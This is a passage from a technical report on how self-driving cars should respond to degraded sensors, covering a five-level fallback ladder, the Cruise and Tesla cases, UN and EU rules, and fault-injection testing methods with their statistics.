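| Rely on the remaining sensors | Regions that another type of sensor covers well | A common cause, such as heavy rain, hides the same object from every sensor | As long as the other sensors remain sound and cover the region | The car can drive normally where they show free space, but otherwise has to slow down and withhold some manoeuvres |

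## When to continue with limits and when to stop

The car in the running example can usually resolve the cluster at 30 m within a second or so. But mud that a washer cannot remove may stay on a sensor for the rest of the trip, so besides slowing down, the planner must decide whether to continue the trip. It needs an ordered set of responses, from mild limits to a full stop, with a trigger for each and a rule for returning to a milder one.

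### Five levels of response

*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a degradation, where a fault reduces a function's performance, from a failure, where the function is lost altogether. The car should usually continue with limits after a degradation and stop after a failure, so it has to work out which has occurred. It cannot directly measure some of the relevant quantities, such as its chance of missing a pedestrian, so the paper suggests substitutes it can measure, such as disagreement among several versions of the same network, the time of day, the weather and the car's speed.

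The ladder below uses triggers of this kind. The times are illustrative.

| Response | Trigger | Evidence needed to return to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal driving | No fault flag affects the planned path | – |
| 2. Lower speed or fewer manoeuvres | A flagged region affects the path, but the car still has enough trusted road to keep moving | The flagged sensor agrees with another sensor about that region for 5 s |
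| 3. Leave the route at the next safe place | The flag lasts more than 2 minutes, cleaning fails, or a second sensor starts to degrade | Cleaning has worked and the sensor passes its checks for 30 s |
| 4. Stop at the roadside | The car can no longer reach that place safely, but still has trusted data for the lane edge and the verge | The car passes a full check while stopped, and the cause has gone |
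| 5. Stop in the lane | The car has no trusted path to the roadside, or may have hit someone | A person confirms that the car can move safely |

Levels 3 to 5 lead to a minimal risk condition, which the car reaches through a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car can tighten its limits by several levels at once but should relax them one level at a time. In the running example, gentle braking for the cluster is level 2, and the car returns to level 1 if camera and radar rule out an object. Mud on the LiDAR window would take it to level 2, then to level 3 if washing fails.

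The planner needs to decide earlier in heavy rain because rain can degrade every sensor at once (a common-cause failure). Pulling over requires trusted data about the lane edge, the verge and any cyclist beside the car. If the planner waits until the rain has degraded every sensor, it can no longer pull over (level 4) and has to stop in the lane.

### Preventing rapid switching

A car that keeps changing level brakes and accelerates for no visible reason, which is uncomfortable for passengers and hard for following drivers to predict. Suppose mud covers part of the LiDAR window and the detector recognises it in 95% of sweeps. If the car lifts its limits after n clean sweeps in a row, then at 10 Hz it will lift them wrongly about

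600 · 0.95 · 0.05ⁿ

times a minute. That is 28 times a minute for n = 1, 1.4 times for n = 2 and once in 14 minutes for n = 3.

The formula assumes that the detector's misses are independent, but a change in the light could hide the same mud for a whole second, so the delay should last several seconds. A car that drives at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h for an extra 5 s loses only 2 s. The car should step down without such a delay, because it may need that time to brake.

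Using separate thresholds to impose and lift a limit also helps. For instance, the car could limit its speed when the trusted distance ahead falls below 30 m and lift the limit only after that distance has stayed above 40 m for 5 s. With one threshold at 30 m, the limit would switch on and off every few moments if the distance varied between 29 and 31 m. If the same flag returns three times in ten minutes, the car should keep its limits until someone has inspected the sensor.

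An expired flag is weak evidence that the sensor has recovered, since the detector may have stopped detecting the fault. Testing the sensor on a known object gives stronger evidence. If the camera and radar both show a parked van in the formerly flagged region, a working LiDAR should detect it too. This test is not possible on an empty road, so the car may have to keep its limits until a suitable object comes into view.

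### Why stopping is also a risk

Stopping in a freeway lane at night can be fatal. On 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway at about 9.25 pm. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the driver. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am, and a pickup truck hit it from behind, killing the driver. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla's reports confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged in both cars. Tesla blacked out the description of events in the public versions, so they do not show why the cars stopped or whether a sensor fault played any part.

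The danger of stopping depends on how far away other drivers can see the stopped car. American road design assumes a reaction time of 2.5 s and a braking rate of 3.4 m/s². Under these assumptions, a driver needs 214 m to stop from 110 km/h and 63 m from 50 km/h. A car that stops just beyond a bend or crest may give following drivers much less distance than that. The planner should therefore use its map to choose a visible place, even if that means driving slightly further.

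A simple comparison can help to decide between driving on and stopping in the lane. Let r_d be the risk per minute of driving on with limits, T the minutes needed to reach a safe place, r_s the risk per minute of standing in the lane, and S the minutes until someone moves the car. If the risk at the safe place is negligible, driving on is better when

r_d · T < r_s · S, or r_d / r_s < S / T.

Suppose a lay-by is 2 minutes away and help would take 20 minutes to arrive. Driving to the lay-by is safer than stopping in the lane unless each minute of driving is more than ten times as dangerous as a minute standing there. On a motorway, driving on would probably be safer for a car that has lost part of its side view, but it would not be for a car with no trusted view ahead. Standing still is much less dangerous on a quiet residential street, so stopping becomes the better choice at a lower level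 of driving risk.

A stopped car can also block an ambulance or a fire engine. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new state rules, introduced after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, that require operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan. A shared cause, such as a storm, can make many cars in a fleet stop at the same time, and the operator may not have enough staff to move them. The car should stop where an emergency vehicle can pass, and police or firefighters need a way to move it or have it moved.

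### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Moving to the roadside is not always safer than stopping in the lane. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

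Cruise said in a recall report filed with NHTSA that November that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and so directed the car to leave the traffic lane. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after more types of collision.

In January 2024, Cruise published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that one of the car's side cameras had a view of the woman's lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

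Cruise's car misjudged what it had hit and where, then chose a manoeuvre that was safe only if that judgement was right. A planner can avoid this by keeping the car still after a collision until trusted evidence shows that the space beside and beneath it is clear. Roof sensors do not cover that space well (see the section on remaining sensors), so the evidence may have to come from a person. This is why the car goes to level 5 of the ladder above after a possible collision with someone, even if the roadside is free.

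### Two architectures that connect monitors to responses

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a design with two monitors and a second, simpler perception system.

1. Several neural networks process the sensor data separately, and each produces a list of objects.
2. The Function Monitor compares these lists inside a Safe Zone, an area around the car whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. It checks each object's class, distance and size against limits from a hazard analysis.
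3. If one network disagrees too much with the others, a voter leaves its list out and the software fuses the rest.
4. The Anomaly Monitor looks for scenes unlike those in the networks' training data. When it finds one, the design switches to a fallback that uses no neural network. This fallback groups LiDAR points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.
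5. The car then continues with restrictions or performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. If it cannot resolve the problem itself, a remote operator can change its driving mode, order an emergency stop or steer it from a distance.

The design has responses between normal driving and an emergency stop, but the tests covered only the stop. Aslam and colleagues fitted the sensors to a Volkswagen ID.3 and drove it in a car park. In the first test, they put a box with a picture of a car on the road. The camera network labelled it a truck and the LiDAR network gave it no label, so the Function Monitor ordered an emergency stop once the box was inside the Safe Zone. In the second test, a person lay in the car's path, and the Anomaly Monitor flagged the unusual posture and stopped the car. After the researchers retrained the network with data from that encounter, it recognised the person and the monitor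 no longer raised an alarm.

The car had only two networks in these tests, so the voter could not take a majority vote. The researchers had not yet tested the switch to the simpler fallback, and they reported no error rates. The fallback also relies on LiDAR, so switching to it could make matters worse if the LiDAR has been flagged as faulty. The fault flag should therefore be able to block the switch.

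*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) addresses commands that are safe for the next few seconds but make it impossible to complete the trip. A car with a dirty sensor would make a similar mistake by driving past the last lay-by before a tunnel. In a 3 km tunnel at 50 km/h, it would have nowhere to pull over for 3.6 minutes.

Their software predicts what would happen over the next H time steps if the car carried out a command. At each step it checks two conditions. The driving must be safe, which means that the car keeps enough distance from other vehicles, enough time before a possible collision and enough margin to the road's edge. The trip must also remain possible, with its checkpoints within reach, restricted areas avoided and enough of its fuel budget left. If S_p is the set of safe states and S_m the set of states from which the car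 can still complete the trip, the software accepts a command only if

predicted state at step k lies in S_p ∩ S_m, for every k from 1 to H.

Otherwise the car stays in its lane and slows down.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in a simple traffic simulator. They inserted faulty commands to skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use too much of the budget. They ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Trips completed | Impossible trips detected | Restricted area violated |
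|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor for driving safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor for the current state of the trip | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Prediction of both | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The third method detected many of the problems but often reacted too late, so the car completed no more trips than it did without a monitor. It also intervened about 30 times per run, compared with about 5 for the predictive method, whose prediction took only 0.08 ms per step.

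More than a quarter of the trips still failed. The faults were in the commands, not the sensors, and the state of the road came from the simulator, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a flagged region. But a designer could add a condition to S_m that the car can always reach a stopping place with the sensors that are still trusted. The planner would then reject the tunnel before the car entered it.

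### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, cited earlier for its rules on speed and detection range, lets a lane-keeping system ask the driver to take over. According to RDW's *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority, the original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and the later one allows 130 km/h and lane changes. The later version, which the United Nations brought into force on 4 January 2023, contains several duties that match levels of the ladder:

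- The system must check itself for failures and confirm its performance. The regulation's example is that it has detected an object at its declared range at least once since the car started.
- It must have a strategy for conditions that shorten its detection range, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver.
- If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, it must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 s after the request. A severe failure allows it to start at once.
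- During the manoeuvre, it must switch on the hazard lights and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

A robotaxi cannot ask a driver to take over. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum's Japanese delegate explained that the regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, relies more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer therefore largely has to choose and justify its own triggers for slowing down or stopping. Manufacturers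 must also submit to audits of their safety management and keep reporting how their vehicles perform after sale, according to UN News (2026).

A parallel set of UN rules, the Global Technical Regulation, serves countries with other approval systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one amendment describes how a system may respond to a failure, including backup operation, redundancy and removing some driving functions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that another amendment pairs fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for the stopped state, with a deceleration of 4 m/s². At that rate, the car in the running example would need 31 m to stop, slightly more than the 30 m to the cluster. Engineers therefore need to keep emergency braking separate from the gentler manoeuvre that ends a trip.

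The new rules also leave a gap in the evidence about stopping. In April 2026, the engineering standards body SAE noted that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached the required condition in an unsafe place, because the text does not define an unsafe place. GlobalAutoRegs records the same gap for conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre. Stopping on a blind bend could therefore count as a successful fallback unless another reporting duty, such as one for crashes, applied.

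EU Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It allows a vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition only after a human operator or the vehicle's own checks have confirmed that the cause is gone. The ladder above is stricter after a stop in the lane, because it requires a person and does not accept the vehicle's checks alone.

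In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates possible defects once they are on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the American delegate praised the draft global rules in January 2026 and said the country intended to publish them for public comment. The treaty behind those rules requires a country that votes for them to begin its own rule-making process, but not to adopt them. For now, the United States relies on defect investigations for much of what Europe handles through approval rules.

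### The Tesla inquiry

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD concerns the first step in any fallback sequence, which is recognising that the sensors have degraded. FSD requires a driver to supervise it, so its main fallback is to warn that driver. Tesla introduced software to detect degraded cameras when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage (NHTSA, 2026).

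NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed. NHTSA also suspects that some crashes went unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

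In its letter of 2 July, NHTSA requests the details an outsider would need to judge the system. It asks which conditions FSD recognises and drives through, which make it hand over control, and which it cannot recognise. It also asks how long the system takes to detect an obscured view after it first appears, then to issue an alert, and then to disengage. NHTSA wants to know what evidence supported Tesla's 2024 decision to turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. It also asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether this made the system miss more real hazards.

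These intervals add up quickly. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h takes 2 s to recognise fog and 1 s to issue an alert, and the driver then reacts and brakes at the American road-design values. The car covers

27.8 × (2 + 1 + 2.5) + 27.8² / (2 × 3.4) = 266 m

before it stops. At 60 km/h the total is 132 m. In thick fog, a car that only warns the driver may hit something before the driver can stop, so it should also slow down as soon as it detects the problem.

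An engineering analysis can lead to a recall. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on crash data, driver alerts and false braking. Public records show neither a recall nor an end to the inquiry since then, so the alleged defect remains unproven.

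### Waymo's practice in bad weather

Waymo tries to keep its cars from reaching the more restrictive fallback levels. It says that heating and cleaning the sensors lets a car continue "without needing to pull over". The software also distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road. When it detects less grip, it slows the car and adjusts how hard it accelerates and brakes. Waymo tests this on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, and had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions by October 2025.

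Part of the contrast between Waymo and Tesla comes from the sources, because Waymo's description of its own system is weaker evidence than NHTSA's review of Tesla crashes. Waymo's description gives no figures for how often sensor cleaning fails, how quickly the car recognises a blocked sensor, or how much blockage makes it stop. The questions NHTSA asked Tesla would be just as useful for judging a Waymo car.

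Waymo's cars also share their weather measurements with the rest of the fleet in their city, and the company sets rules for when they may operate in local conditions. An operator can use such information to keep cars out of a storm before it degrades their sensors, while they can still finish their trips and park normally.

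## Testing the fallbacks

Keeping a fleet out of a storm does not help a car that picks up mud or a stray reflection on a clear day. To test the fallbacks, engineers have to cause such faults on purpose and let the car react. This requires closed-loop tests, in which the system's decisions change what its sensors detect next. If the car brakes for the cluster at 30 m, it takes its next LiDAR sweep from further back than it would have at full speed. A recorded drive continues at the original speed even if the software commands braking, so engineers can't use it to tell whether braking helped.

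### A test matrix

Tests should vary the fault and the flag that reports it separately. A test that always supplies a correct flag shows how the planner uses good information, but a real detector is sometimes late or wrong. The fault can vary in type (such as missing points, false points or noise), location (the car's own lane, the next lane, the roadside) and duration (0.3 s, 5 s, the rest of the trip). The flag has five conditions.

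| Flag | Test set-up | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The flag matches the fault in place and time | The car treats the gap as clear road |
| Late | The flag arrives 0.5 s after the fault begins | Bad data stay in the grid and the tracks |
| Missing | There is a fault but no flag | The car hits a hidden object or brakes for a ghost |
| Misplaced | The flag covers an area 2 m to one side of the fault | The car trusts the bad data and distrusts good data |
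| False | The flag covers sound data | False exclusion of a real object, or needless braking |

Every combination needs one run with a real object in the region and one without, because the same flag error can have opposite effects. A late flag for a ghost object makes the car brake unnecessarily. If the fault has hidden a pedestrian, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers another 6.9 m when the flag is 0.5 s late.

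Six fault types, four places and three durations give 72 faults. Combined with the four flag conditions that involve a fault, and with the object present or absent, they make 576 tests. False flags add 24 more, for a total of 600. Four measurements matter in each:

- **Collisions**, along with the smallest distance to any other road user, since near misses are more common and so give more information per run.
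- **Needless braking**, compared with the same scenario without the fault or flag.
- **Time to respond**, from the start of the fault (not the arrival of the flag) to the first change in speed or path.
- **Time to recover**, from the end of the fault until the car lifts its limits. A car that lifts them while the fault is still there has failed too.

Running each scenario with and without the flag shows what the flag contributes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a comparison of this kind that counts the failures a monitor prevents and its unnecessary interventions. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) turns the comparison into three scores: safety gain (the hazard the monitor removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (the useful operation the monitor prevents). Availability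 cost can be high. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-guided aircraft landing, a combination of monitors caught about half of the inputs that caused errors, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

Tests should also vary the manoeuvre. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on the type of computer used in vehicles, connected it to a simulator, and dropped 10% of the camera frames. The car completed 94.16% of its runs when following another vehicle, but only 54.58% when overtaking. They also trained a language model to write such tests. Its overtaking tests were somewhat too easy, as the car succeeded in 62.33% of them with the same fault.

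Published experiments cover only parts of this matrix. VG-SAF's simulated faults lasted for the whole route, so its experiments did not test recovery. The NuPlan scenarios gave the risk monitor almost exact information about each error. Most other studies inject a fault without flagging it to the driving system.

### FADE: searching for faults that cause bad driving

FADE, a test method by Tian and colleagues, searches for sensor faults that make Baidu's Apollo software drive unsafely. It includes models of 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults, each with adjustable settings. For raindrops on a lens, the settings include the length, angle and transparency of the streaks. The search works as follows:

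1. The simulated car drives a scenario without a fault. FADE uses the scenario only if the car reaches its destination without colliding, obstructing anyone, speeding or running a red light.
2. The car repeats the scenario with several randomly chosen versions of the fault.
3. FADE scores each version by how much it shortens the smallest estimated time to a collision and how far it moves the car from its fault-free path.
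4. A genetic algorithm keeps the four best versions, mixes their settings and makes small random changes. It stops when the same four remain on top for three generations.
5. The fault counts as a cause of violations in that scenario if more than five of its versions led to one.

Comparing runs with and without the fault excludes scenarios that Apollo would have failed anyway. Tian and colleagues used 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows some of the average results.

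| Sensor | Fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Camera | Partly covered lens | 25.8 |
| Camera | Mud spots | 24.9 |
| Camera | Raindrops | 10.2 |
| Camera | Dust | 1.8 |
| Camera | Tilted camera | 0.6 |
| LiDAR | Tilted sensor | 95.0 |
| LiDAR | Rain, snow or dirt on the surface | 85.8 |
| LiDAR | Interference from other LiDARs | 78.6 |
| LiDAR | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |

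Even the least harmful LiDAR fault, noise from a failing circuit, caused 51 violations, more than any camera fault. This fits the earlier finding that many fusion networks rely mainly on LiDAR, so in an Apollo-like system, good fault flags matter most for LiDAR. FADE searches for the most harmful settings, so these numbers are not failure rates. A score of 95 means that it found a dangerous tilt in nearly every scenario, not that a slightly tilted LiDAR causes trouble 95% of the time. Randomly chosen settings produced fewer violations.

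The fault model also affects how many violations the search finds. Tian and colleagues ran the same search on the same scenarios with two fault models, and it found 95.9 violations with their own model and 52.5 with a simpler model of misaligned sensors from an earlier benchmark.

They then tried to reproduce some of the failures with a real car running Apollo. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the LiDAR, and shone a strong light at both sensors. For each fault they selected ten simulated violations, and they repeated the selection five times. On average, the real car also failed in 60% of the cases with paper, 62% with confetti, 82% with the LiDAR tilted, 80% with it moved and 92% with the light.

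The simulator was therefore a useful guide to real failures, and the strong light was a common-cause failure that fusion could not fix. But the road tests used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They included only cases that had already failed in simulation, so they don't show how often a fault that looks harmless in the simulator would cause a failure on the road. FADE also tests the driving system without flags. A test of the fallbacks would add a third run to each pair, with the same fault and a flag.

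### Injecting errors into the scene description

Simulating every laser pulse takes a lot of computing power. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the description of the scene that perception passes to the control software. The method can delete a vehicle, add one, shift positions or delay the information without modelling the sensor fault that would cause the error.

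Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights, finding a gap between five vehicles with right of way. The simulation ran 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them. The table shows the odds of a collision relative to the odds in the error-free runs. Collisions were rare in the error-free runs (odds of about 0.01), so doubling the odds roughly doubles the probability.

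| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Of these faults, the blind region is the closest to careless masking. The software removed every crossing vehicle within a wedge 40° to 60° wide without signalling to the controller that anything was missing, so the controller planned as if the wedge were clear. Marking masked space as unknown should prevent this mistake. Phantom vehicles did less harm, but all the other traffic was crossing traffic, so needless braking could not cause a rear-end crash.

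Hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, while doing the same with the third cut them to about a quarter. A delay of 0.29 s had no significant effect on collisions, but one of 0.58 s tripled the odds. A test of late flags should therefore use several delays, since a single short one could miss the point where lateness becomes dangerous.

In the runs with "permanent" errors, one random draw at the start decided whether the error occurred at all, with one of five probabilities between 1% and 50%. If the runs were spread evenly over these probabilities, only about 18% of them contained an error, so the reported odds (3.86 times the baseline) understate the effect of a lasting fault.

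The distance results have a more serious problem. In the same "permanent" runs, the smallest distance to another vehicle was on average 1.73 m shorter than the baseline of 8.62 m. Errors occurred in 18% of the runs, so to cause this they would have to shorten the distance by about 9.5 m in each of those runs, which is impossible because it exceeds the baseline distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results are more believable, because the odds of a collision did not rise significantly at probabilities of 1% and 5% and reached 8.53 times the baseline at 50%.

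The perception and control software were simple, and there was only one junction, so the exact figures won't carry over to other cars. The technique suits the test matrix well, because a fault flag is also a message to the planner, and engineers can delay, shift or delete it in the same way. One laptop ran all the simulations, and there were enough of them to have covered the matrix's 600 tests about 30 times.

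### From recordings to a real street

Many robustness studies apply faults to recorded data and measure how much the output changes. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) checked whether these measurements predict what a car does on the road. They collected 72 perturbations, 41 for cameras and 31 for LiDAR, including noise, blur, weather and missing areas. They first applied the perturbations to a recording, then ran them on the car's computers to find out which were fast enough, and finally applied perturbations to live sensor data while the car drove.

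The car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove at 20 km/h on parts of a 450 m public street with three curves and parked vehicles jutting into the lane. In the camera tests, a neural network turned each image directly into a steering command. In the LiDAR tests, a modular system grouped the laser points into objects and planned a path around them. The researchers began with the strongest level of each perturbation and tried weaker ones only if the car failed.

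Offline scores predicted driving failures poorly. The rank correlation with the failure rate on the street was 0.56 for steering error on recorded images and 0.40 for the share of objects that the LiDAR system lost (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation). None of the five camera tests with the largest offline steering errors was among the five with the highest failure rates on the street. For LiDAR, two of the five were.

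The LiDAR results for local damage show the problem most clearly. The last three rows below involve damage only to points on detected objects.

| LiDAR perturbation | Detections kept offline, on average | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Regions cut out of the scan | 94.4% | Finished at the strongest level |
| Parts cut out of objects | 97.4% | Finished at the strongest level |
| Gaussian noise on objects | 93.6% | Collision at all three levels |
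| Uniform noise on objects | 97.0% | Collision at all three levels |

Cutting out parts of objects and adding uniform noise had almost the same effect offline, but the car finished the route with the cutouts and crashed with the noise. During the drives, parked vehicles briefly vanished from the list of detected objects. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this disrupted the planner, and an average over all frames would hide these disappearances. The software that added the noise also delayed the data by about 110 ms, but this probably doesn't explain the crashes, because cutting regions out of the scan caused a similar delay and the car still finished.

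Missing patches harmed the camera system more. With patches cut out of the image, the car finished at severity level 2 of 5, steered too little in a bend at level 3, and steered so erratically at levels 4 and 5 that the run could not properly start.

These results give some support to masking a noisy LiDAR cluster instead of leaving it in, but the experiments did not test a fallback. Neither driving system received a flag, so neither could respond by slowing down or marking a region as unknown. The runs tested whether the car could pass parked vehicles on a street with no pedestrian crossings, so they don't show whether it would stop for a person in the missing region. The camera and LiDAR results also came from different driving systems, so they don't show that gaps in camera data are worse for driving in general than gaps in LiDAR data.

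*Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles* (Matos, 2025) found the opposite pattern for faults that affect a whole LiDAR. It tested Autoware in a simulator with LiDAR, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but no camera. When the LiDAR stopped sending data, the car drove on and crashed in all five runs. When strong noise shifted the points by 2% to 10% of their range, the car stopped without a collision in all five runs. Whether missing data or noise is worse therefore depends on the software and on how much of the data is affected, so a test matrix needs both.

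One run per test is also too few. Matos repeated one test 25 times across five places on the route, with strong noise in the gyroscope, which measures how fast the car turns. The car crashed in 15 runs, left its lane or route in 6 and stopped safely in 4.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the steering network on images with simulated damage, then tested it against the original on the full street, with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, in low sun and on wet ground. The retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed only one. Such evidence from a real car with real dirt is rare, but the researchers trained and tested both networks on the same street.

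### How little a clean record proves

Twelve runs without a failure are encouraging, but they leave a lot of room for bad luck. If a system fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

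After 12 runs without a failure, the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 22% on the failure rate. After 300 the bound is about 1%, so 300 clean runs do not rule out one failure in every hundred. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 met one such situation a day, that rate would mean ten failures a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
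| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Medical researchers use the same approximation for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects does not prove a treatment harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A self-driving test that records only collisions would miss a car passing 10 cm from a cyclist.

Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% from 299 to about 474. Engineers have to choose the number of runs in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that extending a test after a failure raises the chance of approving an unsafe system above the stated level. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) instead combines test results with earlier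 beliefs about the software to calculate how many more failure-free results would restore confidence after a failure. The answer depends on those beliefs, and under one set of them a single failure reduces the confidence to zero.

For road driving, ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a broken part, has a similar rule for test distance:

distance = −ln(α) / acceptable rate,

where α is the accepted chance of a wrong approval. With α = 5% and an acceptable rate of one dangerous event per million kilometres, the car has to drive 3 million km without one. Suppose a flagged region that matters to the car's path comes up once every 1,000 km. Collecting 300 of them would then take 300,000 km of ordinary driving, which is why engineers need to inject faults.

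The calculation covers only the mix of situations in the test. Suppose one of the 600 combinations in the matrix always ends in a crash, and engineers pick 300 runs at random from the matrix. The chance that none of them includes that combination is

(1 − 1/600)³⁰⁰ = 61%.

Bounding the failure rate at 1% for each combination separately would take about 180,000 runs. A guided search like FADE's is a better way to find the dangerous combinations, but its runs can't be treated as a random sample because the search selects for danger.

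Repeating one simulated scenario 300 times with small changes provides little evidence about other streets, since the runs share the same road layout and simulator errors. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) adds that the failure rate may change when the surroundings or the software change. After an update to the fault detector or the planner, earlier runs without failures count as evidence only if engineers can show that the update did not make the tested behaviour worse.
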